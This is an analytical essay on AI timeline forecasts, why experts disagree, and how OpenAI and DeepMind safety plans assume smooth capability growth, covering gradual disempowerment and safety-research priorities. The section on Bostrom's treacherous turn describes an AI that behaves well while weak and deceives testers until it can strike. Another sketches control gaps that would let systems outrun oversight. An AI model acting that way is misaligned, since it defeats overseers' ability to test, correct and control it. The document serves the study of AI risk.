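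| Anthropic staff, August 2026 | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% |
| American adults, August 2026 | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% |

The 91% and the 2050 in this table are compatible. One great discovery requires extraordinary ability in one field, while the panel's AGI has to do every office job well and fairly cheaply. Someone could expect the discovery in 2029 and AGI two decades later. Even the Forecasting Research Institute describes its milestone in two ways. In the main text of its announcement, it compares AI with a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation, but in a footnote it compares AI with the best humans on the vast majority of tasks.

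The institute had already had a problem with wording when it launched the panel in 2025. It asked panelists to predict how their fellow panelists would later describe AI progress, then reported the answers as the probabilities of slower and faster progress. But a panelist who is certain that progress will be middling might still predict that 30% of colleagues will call it rapid, without believing that rapid progress has a 30% chance. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the problem, according to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

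*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out that a group's forecast may also change only because different people answered. The institute avoided this in its 2026 survey by comparing the 2025 and 2026 answers of 264 people who took both surveys. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

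The full panel's answers on this scale can support both framings. Experts gave the highest probability, 35%, to AI being about as important as electricity by 2040, which is the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor use. But they also gave a 24% chance that it would be about as important as agriculture and an 11% chance that it would be about as important as the rise of humans, so they thought AI was just as likely to be more important than electricity as to be about equal to it.

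### Where the arguments part

Surveys record what people expect but provide little information about their reasons. In *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025 and since revised, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find exactly where people's arguments diverge. They used interviews from April 2018 to March 2026 on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where many AI researchers have appeared.

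Two language models separately broke each guest's case into a conclusion and its premises, and a third model combined their results. The models labeled each premise as a fact about the present, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgment. They also added premises the speaker had relied on but not stated. A typical argument had five premises.

The study's main example compares Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can permanently control superintelligence. LeCun concludes that people can manage catastrophic risks through gradual development, partly because countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that an existential catastrophe leaves no second chance. Both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree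 about whether new abilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Koçak and colleagues call this a root disagreement because settling it would also resolve four of the pair's other disagreements.

The models then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. For these pairs, the table compares what the speakers talked about with what they fundamentally disagreed about. The figures for definitions are what remains after subtracting the other four types.

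| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | about 5% | about 4% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements are about forecasts or causes. Not all of these concern speed or takeoff, and the study does not count the ones that do separately. Some optimists, for example, make a causal argument unrelated to timing, that AI will not develop dangerous drives because people design it, whereas evolution shaped animals. Speed still comes up often on both sides. The optimists' most common argument was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, and one of the pessimists' main arguments was that technology is outpacing human oversight.

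In the debate about jobs, 47.8% of the root disagreements were about forecasts. The main question was whether new jobs will replace old ones as they have in the past, a question that is also central to the gradual view.

These numbers describe the guests of one podcast, who are not a random sample of informed people. Human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but that check did not cover the harder step of deciding where two arguments conflict. Speakers also left 42.5% of their value judgments unstated, so the models had to infer them and may have missed some conflicts over values. Koçak and colleagues reply that an earlier project, in which opposing experts argued for months, also traced their disagreement to forecasts and causes. Those experts' views barely converged, which suggests that identifying a disagreement is much easier than resolving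 it.

The dispute over METR's report follows the same pattern. It is more about the cause and future of Anthropic's speed-up than about the speed-up itself. Evidence can in principle settle such disagreements, but for forecasts, much of it won't be available until the predicted date.

### Track records

One way to choose between forecasters is to compare their track records. In one well-known recent miss, forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one. A single miss proves little, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times, but it should still shift some trust. If a reader had trusted two forecasters equally, and one had given the gold medal a 2.3% chance and the other 25%, the result would be a reason to trust the second about eleven times as much on similar questions.

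Later forecasting errors were also underestimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a very hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Newer models such as GPT-5.2 soon did so well that the institute concluded the experts were substantially underestimating progress.

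The same thing happened during the survey in spring 2026. Experts predicted that by the end of the year, the longest tasks an AI could complete with 80% reliability would take people 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Even at METR's slower long-run rate, that figure would more than double by the end of December.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) had also put a 60% chance on AI solving, or helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In November 2026, AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The forecast was not wrong, since it gave the event better than even odds, but the event came about 14 years before the deadline.

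People who predicted fast change have a longer history of mistakes. In 1965, I. J. Good thought someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. That year Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Conitzer (2026) recalls in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that such overpromising, and the "AI winters" that followed when interest and funding collapsed, made academics wary of forecasts.

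According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. At the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models available, still failed about half the time on software tasks that take people a little over five hours. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in early 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things "by 2026 or 2027". That prediction has another year to come true. During 2025, *AI 2027* also moved its predicted dates later, and it has since moved them earlier again.

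The forecasts that proved too cautious were mostly about scores on tests and contests, while those that proved too bold were mostly about general intelligence. Both errors are consistent with AI improving faster on tasks that a computer can score than on other tasks. A good record of forecasting benchmarks is therefore a stronger reason to trust someone's forecast for the next benchmark than their date for superintelligence.

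Famous forecasting mistakes are a biased sample, because people remember the extreme ones. Vague framings rarely enter the record, because nobody can score them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* remarks that everybody calls AI progress fast, but few people say exactly how fast or whether anyone saw it coming.

### The argument from interests

Some people think the disagreement comes from self-interest and has little to do with evidence, because each group describes AI in the way that benefits it. A company that says superintelligence is near can justify enormous investment, and if governments respond with costly licensing rules, large companies can bear the expense more easily than small ones. Safety organizations may find it easier to raise money when the danger looks urgent. The gradual view suits companies that want no new rules, and it keeps the expertise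 of scholars who study earlier technologies relevant. Academics also have reputations to protect, and a professor who wrongly predicts upheaval may look foolish to colleagues who remember the AI winters.

In September 2026, several AI chief executives called for a slowdown, and China dismissed the call as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

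Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) make a more careful argument in *The Stories We Govern By*, one that doesn't require anyone to be insincere. They think a shared story about AI influences which policies and research seem worth funding. They compared three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns of extinction and wants international limits on AI development. The investor Marc Andreessen sees technology as the source of nearly all progress and regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute focuses on people harmed by current systems and wants communities to be able to refuse such systems.

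According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, each story makes AI's path look fixed and so narrows the choice of policies. This describes the first manifesto poorly, because calling on governments to halt AI development assumes that they can. One text is also weak evidence about a whole movement, and none of the three texts represents Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But Oldenburg and Papyshev are probably right that stories have effects of their own. Research they cite on four national AI strategies found that promises about AI can lock countries into a course, because investments require returns. A prediction of rapid progress may even help bring that progress about if it attracts money for chips.

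A speaker's interests can explain why they make a claim and affect how much a listener should learn from it, but they do not show that the claim is false. For example, a reader who gives a 30% chance to superintelligence arriving soon might hear a company executive say that it will. If the executive would say so with 90% probability if it were true and 80% if it were false, the reader should move only to about 33%. If a speaker with nothing to gain would say it with 80% probability if it were true and 20% if it were false, the reader should move to about 63%. The executive's interest makes the statement very weak evidence, but it gives the reader no reason to go below 30%. Whether someone with such an interest, like Amodei, should have the power to set the pace of AI development is a separate question.

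The argument also applies to every camp, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another. People often use it in a form that nothing could disprove. If a company calls its product safe, they say it wants customers, and if it calls the product dangerous, they say it wants to look powerful or burden its rivals with regulation. Because the argument explains both statements equally well, it doesn't help anyone decide which to believe.

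Statements are more informative when the speaker gives something up to make them. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of work on pretraining there and at OpenAI. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt." He added that executives often sound calmer in the press than in private. His account is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong, and colleagues who talk every day may share the same mistake. Conitzer's view is also informative, because he knows why academics distrust such forecasts and still writes that today's AI makes recursive self-improvement seem plausible.

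Interests matter most where outsiders can't check a company's claims, as with the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, and least where anyone can check the result, as with a computer-verified proof.

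## Safety plans built on smooth progress

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both base their safety plans on the assumption that AI's abilities will rise without large jumps. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, a developer can learn from how it fails and improve the safeguards for the next one. After a large jump, a model may have abilities that the old safeguards weren't designed for, and the first serious failure may be too severe to recover from.

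### Bostrom's treacherous turn

The fear of having only one chance owes much to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines decades in which AI takes over trucks, trains and military drones. The early systems cause accidents, but smarter ones cause fewer, so people conclude from good data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a general AI and test it in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the outside world. Its behavior improves as they make it more intelligent, so they let it out, with disastrous results.

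A weak AI with bad aims may do best by cooperating until it is strong enough to strike, so testers can learn little from its good behavior about what it will do later. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. It can happen even if the AI did not plan it from the start. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can only do that by being helpful, charming and profitable. Once it is intelligent enough, it discovers that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Testing the earlier system for deception would not have revealed the danger, because the system was not yet deceiving anyone.

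*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) argues that much of the case in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* depends on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The jump supports Bostrom's claims that a single AI could gain a decisive lead over everyone else, that trial and error could not solve the alignment problem, and that a treacherous turn was likely. AI Impacts similarly thinks that a single all-important deployment arguably requires a large discontinuity. By 2019, Christiano and Katja Grace of AI Impacts no longer relied on a jump, and argued that even if misaligned AI arrived gradually, it could lead to a future that is no longer determined by human values. *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) also points out that AGI could arrive gradually and still improve explosively afterward, which would leave developers little time to learn from it.

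The treacherous turn does not require a jump, however. In Bostrom's story, the researchers raise the AI's intelligence gradually. Smooth progress helps mainly because a moderately capable AI would probably attempt deceptions and fail, or show the sponsor problem in a milder form, such as flattery. This would warn developers, if they understood what they were seeing.

The argument resumed in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence. In *More Was Possible*, her review for Asterisk, Clara Collier argued that people will have more than one chance to make AI safe if progress is continuous, even if it is relatively fast. *Contra Collier on IABIED* disputes this. Collier replied in the comments that she doesn't think gradual progress guarantees safety, and that she would agree the risk of everyone dying is unacceptably high.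 She objects to the book's certainty.

A comment on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, another post about the book, replies well to the "more than one shot" argument. It contrasts a period when people can observe failures and learn from them with a later one when "failure kills the observer". Nobody can practice on the second period, however smooth the transition. The post itself expresses doubt that there is a single threshold beyond which everything is lost. Collier is right that smooth progress allows more practice, but the value of that practice depends on how closely the last AI that people could stop resembles the first one that they could not. The two might have almost the same abilities and still behave differently, because the second could do things that people would have stopped the first from doing.

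### OpenAI's series of systems

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, OpenAI explained its safety policy partly by how it expected AI to progress. It wrote that it had once thought of AGI as a "discontinuous moment" when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

OpenAI drew opposite policies from expecting a sudden jump in AI capabilities and from expecting continuous progress. If there will be a jump, a company can only rehearse for it, by treating today's systems with more caution than their power seems to justify. OpenAI said it had done this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator that it initially withheld. If progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. In that case, OpenAI wrote, deployment "aids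 rather than opposes safety". The company therefore adopted iterative deployment, the release of a series of increasingly capable models, which also gives society time to adapt.

The policy helps because a large number of users will find abilities and failures that a company's own testers miss. But OpenAI cautions that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model becomes too risky, the company may restrict it to trusted users, or release technologies that the AI developed but not the AI itself.

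But continuity alone does not guarantee that releasing one model makes the next one safer. Lessons must also carry over from one model to the next, and failures must stay small enough to recover from. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative questioned the first condition in an interview for Nolan (2025), *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. He said that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time, and that some of OpenAI's systems might differ a lot from their predecessors. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, questioned the second, warning that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful abilities before anyone has fully dealt with them.

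MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which gives its author's views and not necessarily the institute's, accuses OpenAI of "doublespeak" about timelines. OpenAI suggested that continuous progress would be more manageable. It also expected the effects of AGI to begin within a few years, and thought the world after AGI would probably differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s. These claims are consistent, because continuous progress can be fast. But OpenAI could predict such large changes and still be unprepared for them, so the response is right that expecting them makes continuity much less reassuring.

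Its other main criticism is that OpenAI's plan relies on the belief that people can use more intelligent AI to help align superintelligence, which OpenAI admits is "not yet proven". An AI able to solve that problem might also be able to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows how far apart the two levels of ability are. If the dangerous level comes first, the plan fails even if progress is smooth. The response concludes that a company building something it thinks might cause extinction should have to show that it won't.

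The response is less convincing when it accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own earlier warning. OpenAI offered AI-written critiques, which help people notice flaws in an AI's work, as an example of a safety method that improves as AI does. The response objects that this research dates from 2022, and that a year later OpenAI said its current techniques would not scale to superintelligence. But that warning was about techniques that rely on unaided human supervision, and the critiques are an attempt to make up for that weakness, though they may not be enough.

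### Did the view produce the plan?

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI and was closely involved in the GPT-2 release, disputes the company's account of its history. He praised most of OpenAI's statement, but wrote that the company had released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one, as iterative deployment recommends. Nolan reports that Brundage asked how much of this had depended on expecting a sudden AGI and answered, "None of it". In the statement, OpenAI gives "malicious applications" as its reason for holding GPT-2 back. This partly supports Brundage, because people can misuse a text generator whether or not AGI will arrive suddenly.

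If Brundage is right, OpenAI was already practicing something like iterative deployment before it adopted the view that supposedly led to it. The view may still have changed how the company used iterative deployment, which is what worries him most. He thinks the statement treats concerns as alarmist unless there is overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that without such evidence the company will "just keep shipping". In its response, MIRI suspects that OpenAI needed to have changed its mind about something, because many of its decisions would be dangerous by its own earlier standards.

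One way to test whether a belief guides a policy is to ask whether the policy would change if the belief were false. A company that releases models because progress is continuous should be able to say how large a jump would make it stop. OpenAI named no such jump. Its limits depend on how dangerous a model is, which would be sensible whether it expected continuous or discontinuous progress. The belief in continuity therefore seems to justify OpenAI's general policy of releasing models more than it decides any particular release. A belief can be both convenient and true, so this is not evidence that progress is discontinuous.

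### DeepMind's approximate continuity

A month after OpenAI's statement, Google DeepMind stated the assumption much more explicitly. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call it "approximate continuity" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They assume that general AI ability will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort. They can therefore prepare for the abilities they foresee over the next several increases in scale and leave more powerful ones for later. For example, if they expect models to become better at hacking, they can improve their systems for detecting misuse before that happens.

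They also specify which jumps the plan could tolerate. No single jump can take a model from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. Jumps must be rare enough for developers to handle each one at reasonable expense. They must also affect only narrow abilities, so that the model's other weaknesses still limit the harm it can do. For example, a model that suddenly became excellent at finding software flaws but remained poor at planning would fit the assumption, while one that suddenly improved at everything would not.

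Shah and colleagues offer four kinds of evidence. The first is that large jumps are rare in the history of technology, as AI Impacts had already found. When many people work hard to improve something, the work divides into many smaller problems. If all of them need solving, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If progress on one can replace progress on another, total progress is the sum of many contributions, so a single surprise changes it less.

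They also cite studies of how well researchers can predict broad benchmark scores. In one, predictions for models trained with ten times as much computing power were off by up to 20 percentage points. In another, researchers predicted average error across 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the computing power. These results support a smooth trend, but a 20-point error is large for safety planning, because a model that scores 80% when its developer expected 60% makes half as many mistakes as expected.

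Narrow tasks are less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% accuracy in one step. Their two examples, from GPT-3 and GPT-4, each involved an increase in training computation of roughly tenfold or more. Some apparent jumps come from the scoring. If an answer earns credit only when every token is right, steady gains per token can raise the score abruptly, much as small gains in reliability can abruptly raise the success rate on long tasks. A measure that gave partial credit would show a smooth rise. But Shah and colleagues concede that this doesn't fully justify assuming smooth progress, because people often care about the all-or-nothing score. For example, code that is 90% right may be neither useful nor dangerous until the last mistake is fixed.

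Finally, they say that specific arguments for future jumps seem weak. They take threshold effects most seriously, such as a level of coherent reasoning that makes many new abilities possible at once. Step-by-step reasoning, for instance, only began to help models above a certain size, but overall performance with it then improved smoothly. They also worry that somebody outside a company could discover a way to get much more out of a model that is already public. Users would then suddenly have abilities that no safety test had covered. This possibility is awkward for iterative deployment because the release itself would have created the danger.

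Overall, the evidence makes a large jump in general ability unlikely as long as developers keep increasing their inputs in modest steps. The steeper fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 doesn't refute this, because a change of slope is not a jump and the company's inputs may have changed too.

Shah and colleagues deliberately make no assumptions about how fast AI will progress in calendar time. They think it plausible that AI will automate research. Research effort would then rise very fast, and AI's abilities could rise just as fast while keeping their usual relationship to effort.

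Suppose AI ability rises by one point whenever research effort doubles, and a thorough safety evaluation takes three months. If effort doubles every year, ability rises by a quarter of a point during one evaluation. If AI systems that do research make effort double every month, it rises by three points. Progress is equally continuous in both cases, but in the second the evaluation results are badly out of date when they arrive.

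DeepMind's answer is to have AI do a growing share of the safety work, and eventually the vast majority of it. AI capabilities could then increase suddenly in calendar time but still gradually relative to the amount of thought that has gone into preparing for them. This answer is reasonable only if AI becomes good at safety research as quickly as it becomes good at making AI more capable. Recent models failed to design evaluations that METR's staff could use, which is a bad sign. The objection about aligning superintelligence with AI's help also applies to DeepMind's plan, because an AI that does safety research must itself be trustworthy.

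### Smooth growth and a widening gap

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, provide a simple way to separate smoothness from safety. They define a gap

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI is what AI can do at time t that has serious consequences, and C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, monitor and stop it. The gap widens whenever ability grows faster than control, whether or not either of them ever jumps.

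In the invented example below, AI ability rises by 30% with every release. Safeguards start slightly ahead. The developer learns enough from each release to improve them by two points in one case and one point in the other. A negative gap means the safeguards are still sufficient.

| Release | AI ability | Safeguards (+2 per release) | Gap | Safeguards (+1 per release) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
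| Start | 10.0 | 12 | −2.0 | 12 | −2.0 |
| 1 | 13.0 | 14 | −1.0 | 13 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 16.9 | 16 | 0.9 | 14 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 22.0 | 18 | 4.0 | 15 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 28.6 | 20 | 8.6 | 16 | 12.6 |

When each release adds two points, the safeguards are still sufficient at the first release. At that point, a developer looking back would see that it was still learning and that its policy had always worked. The safeguards fall behind at the second release, although the rate of progress has not changed. If they also improved by 30% each time, they would stay ahead throughout, and the margin would grow from 2 points to 5.7. So the argument that smooth progress leads to safety must also assume that people learn fast enough.

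The one-point case shows why calendar time matters even to a plan with no assumptions about it. Suppose writing laws, hiring experts and reviewing incidents take a fixed number of months, and the developer starts releasing models twice as often. Safeguards then improve half as much between releases. Ability rises no more per release than before, but the margin is gone by the first release.

Smooth progress has an advantage over a jump because the developer's margin shrinks before it disappears, which gives warning. If ability had instead stayed at 10 through the third release and then jumped to 28.6, with safeguards still gaining two points per release, the margin would have grown to eight points just before it disappeared. The warning is useful only if somebody measures the margin and is willing to delay the next release or to slow the growth of ability itself, as pacing proposals would.

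The gap between ability and control is harder to measure than the table suggests. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the two have no common scale, and that a single total could hide a serious weakness in one area behind improvements elsewhere. A widening gap may also be harmless for a while if the margin is large, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. The formula therefore shows that smooth growth can be dangerous, but it doesn't show that control is falling behind. There is some reason to fear that it will, since OpenAI itself wrote that safety is often harder to measure, and so harder to improve, than ability at tasks such as mathematics. Bostrom's argument also implies that developers may overestimate their control if an AI cooperates only while it is weak.

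### A failure during internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that can work on a problem by itself for a very long time. During a limited deployment to staff, the model failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added safeguards and then restored limited access. It reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

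OpenAI argued that the episode supports iterative deployment because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior. The episode is good evidence for starting with a small, closely watched group and keeping the ability to stop, but much weaker evidence for releasing models widely, because the company learned these lessons before expanding access. It also shows that failures can be new even when progress is smooth. Working for longer only extended what earlier models already did, but it made the old tests inadequate.

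### Losing influence without an event

Iterative deployment depends on somebody noticing a failure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without such a failure. This could happen even if no AI seized power and no model was much more capable than the one before.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people because people vote, choose what to buy, and do work that institutions need. In the United States, pay for labor equals about 60% of output, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI replaces most human labor, people lose their main source of income and much of their influence as customers. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens productive and content. If AI also staffs the police and the army, the government no longer has to worry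 about officers refusing orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens.

The change could look like prosperity for a long time. If output grew by 5% a year while labor's share of it fell from 60% by two percentage points a year, total wages would keep rising for nine years, until labor's share reached 42%. After 25 years, output would have more than tripled, but total wages would be only a little over half their starting level.

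Competition drives each step, since a company or country that keeps people in charge risks losing to one that does not. Attempts to correct the problem in one place can make it worse in another. If the government taxes AI companies and gives everybody an income, people can still buy things, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their developers' intentions would not be enough, because every system could do what its users asked while society as a whole drifted away from what people want.

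That conclusion shows a limit of the developers' plans. A company can pause a model that misbehaves, but in this scenario each release may work well and please its customers, so the company has no reason to pause it. Shah and colleagues leave such "structural risks" out of their plan because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot easily create.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The criticism is fair because the scenarios depend on machines that can outcompete people at almost everything. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people will remain better at many jobs for at least 50 years, institutions will still need people. The comparison with oil states is not decisive either. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so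 a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes does not always stop serving them. But Norway still needs its citizens to run the country, and the scenarios would remove that need too.

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this. They would start by measuring it, for example by tracking AI's share of output separately from the shares of labor and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They also propose limiting AI's influence and strengthening human control over important institutions. A steady rise in AI's share of decisions could then serve as a warning, as an incident does for a developer. Governments would need to decide in advance what level should make them act, because no single year's figure would look like an emergency.

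## How expected timing changes what safety researchers work on

Two researchers may fear the same outcome and still choose different work because they expect it at different times. A researcher who expects to have twenty years could sensibly spend them tracking AI's share of corporate decisions. One who thinks superintelligence may arrive in 2028 would probably rather test this year's models for deception.

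### A quick project and a slow one

Invented payoffs make the choice easier to see. Suppose a safety team has time for one project. The quick project adapts known methods to today's models. It is worth 3 if superintelligence arrives before 2029, but only 1 if it arrives later, because models will have changed by then. The slow project develops a new theory, which is worth 0 if superintelligence arrives before 2029 and 3 if it arrives later. If p is the chance of early arrival, the expected values are

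quick = 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

slow = 0p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 3p

| Chance of arrival before 2029 | Quick project | Slow project | Best share of a whole field on quick projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 | 2.4 | 25% |
| 40% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 50% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 64% |
| 80% | 2.6 | 0.6 | 95% |

The projects are equally good choices if the team puts the probability of early arrival at 40%. At 45%, it should choose the quick project, even though it still thinks early arrival is less likely than not. A team whose estimate rises from 20% to 35% should keep the same project, despite the large change in its forecast.

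A whole field should change more gradually than a single team because of diminishing returns. The first people to work on a problem take the best ideas, and later ones add less. The last column assumes that four times as many people achieve twice as much. If the chance of early arrival is 40%, dividing the field evenly between the two kinds of project achieves about 40% more than putting everyone on either one.

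A researcher therefore needs to know both when superintelligence might come and what other researchers are working on. If four-fifths of the field already works on quick projects, the next researcher adds more by joining a slow one, even if superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving early. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests analyzing how the safety community divides its effort. On these assumptions, this analysis could be as useful to a newcomer as another forecast.

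### What gains and what loses

Short timelines most strengthen the case for work on today's models, such as training them to behave well, having AIs check one another, and monitoring them for deception. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They think detailed plans based on techniques that are ready now are most valuable in the 2027 world.

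Methods that work on today's models may fail on better ones. In the 80,000 Hours Podcast interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* (Reed, 2026), Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, says he expects a "phase shift" once models surpass the people who supervise them. All the evidence so far comes from models below that point. Irving recalls that Sparrow, a DeepMind model trained mostly to answer factual questions, was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. After the team also trained it on poetry, it still answered questions acceptably but readily wrote racist poems.

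Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, includes both quick and slow work. A tool that flags likely deception in a current model could be useful within a year, while a full account of how a large model thinks could take much longer. Researchers who expect short timelines have more reason to work on the tool. In April 2025 Amodei described a race between interpretability and AI's growing intelligence, and said Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

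In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (April 2025), Vladimir Nesov argued that basic theory keeps its value even if advanced AI is expected soon and the theory may take decades to become practical. He argued that an unfinished theory can still direct later AI researchers, and that without one, people would have to rely more on AI's own judgment about what to study. He was thinking particularly of decision theory and agent foundations, the mathematical study of systems that pursue goals.

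If Nesov is right, a half-finished theory in the allocation example might be worth 1 instead of 0 when superintelligence comes early. The projects would then tie at a 50% chance of early superintelligence instead of 40%. One commenter on his post thought short timelines would still make such research about ten times less useful. In that case the theory would be worth 0.3, and the tie would move only to 43%. The value of theory therefore depends on how much AI can do with an unfinished one, which is hard to know before trying.

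Someone must also choose to give the fragment to AI. Another commenter warned that AI researchers inside a company are unlikely to pursue a theory that its leaders don't respect. Outsiders could use public models to develop it, but only if companies keep selling access to their best models and outsiders can afford enough computing power.

Training new researchers is less valuable when they will have little time to use what they learn. MacAskill and Taylor think outreach to high-school and college students is worth much less in their 2027 world than in the later ones. Short fellowships lose less of their value, and the field now has many of them. *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* cites a 2025 estimate of about 1,100 full-time staff at AI safety organizations, which is probably a few thousand too low, and a projection of 2,000 to 2,500 research-fellowship places in 2026.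 Many of those places are short or part-time, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But if experienced supervisors are scarce, teaching takes them away from their own research, and that loss matters more when few months remain.

Building institutions usually takes even longer. A strong safety community in China would take years to develop, and a candidate for a junior political office needs time to reach a senior one. Forethought therefore considers work on either more valuable if advanced AI arrives later. Founders can save a little time with incentives. For example, the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed publication, pays its reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews.

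Joining an existing institution is much quicker. Irving thinks many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments or nonprofits, because the companies already employ so many that each one adds less. Governments offer access to national-security knowledge and to other governments, some of which will listen only to another government. He adds that it would probably be bad if all the companies' safety researchers left at once.

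Shorter timelines make it more necessary to use AI for alignment research, but also harder. If people have only two years, AI labor may be the only way to get enough work done. However, MacAskill and Taylor expect little time in the 2027 world between AI that can do this research and superintelligence. They think later arrival would probably bring a slower takeoff, and perhaps a long period in which funders could buy as much AI research labor as they could afford. A researcher who expects an early, fast takeoff should therefore prepare now by stating problems precisely and finding ways to check the answers. It may also make sense to postpone projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering cheap.

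### Whether to concentrate on early arrival

*Timelines to what?*, a 2026 essay from Multiplier, summarizes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's arguments for concentrating on short timelines. Each person working on the problem today matters more if superintelligence arrives early, because by a later date world leaders and many more researchers will probably have started working on it too. Researchers can also aim their work better at an early arrival, because they already know which companies, methods and political leaders are likely to be involved.

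The essay applies this to someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make her 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036, but no more effective after that. Greenblatt roughly expects 15% of what matters in decisions about AI to fall before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and 40% later. She would lose 15 points by studying and gain 18 (40% of 45), so she should enroll. But suppose her work before 2029 counts three times as much because so few others are doing it. She would then lose 45 points by studying and still gain only 18, so she should not enroll.

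Any factor above 1.2 is enough to make her skip the degree, so the factor of three doesn't need to be accurate. It is a weak estimate, since it comes from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and the essay says it could be totally wrong. The result depends more on the assumption that the degree makes her only 40% more effective. If it doubled her effectiveness, it would gain her 45 points, and she would be indifferent between taking the degree and skipping it.

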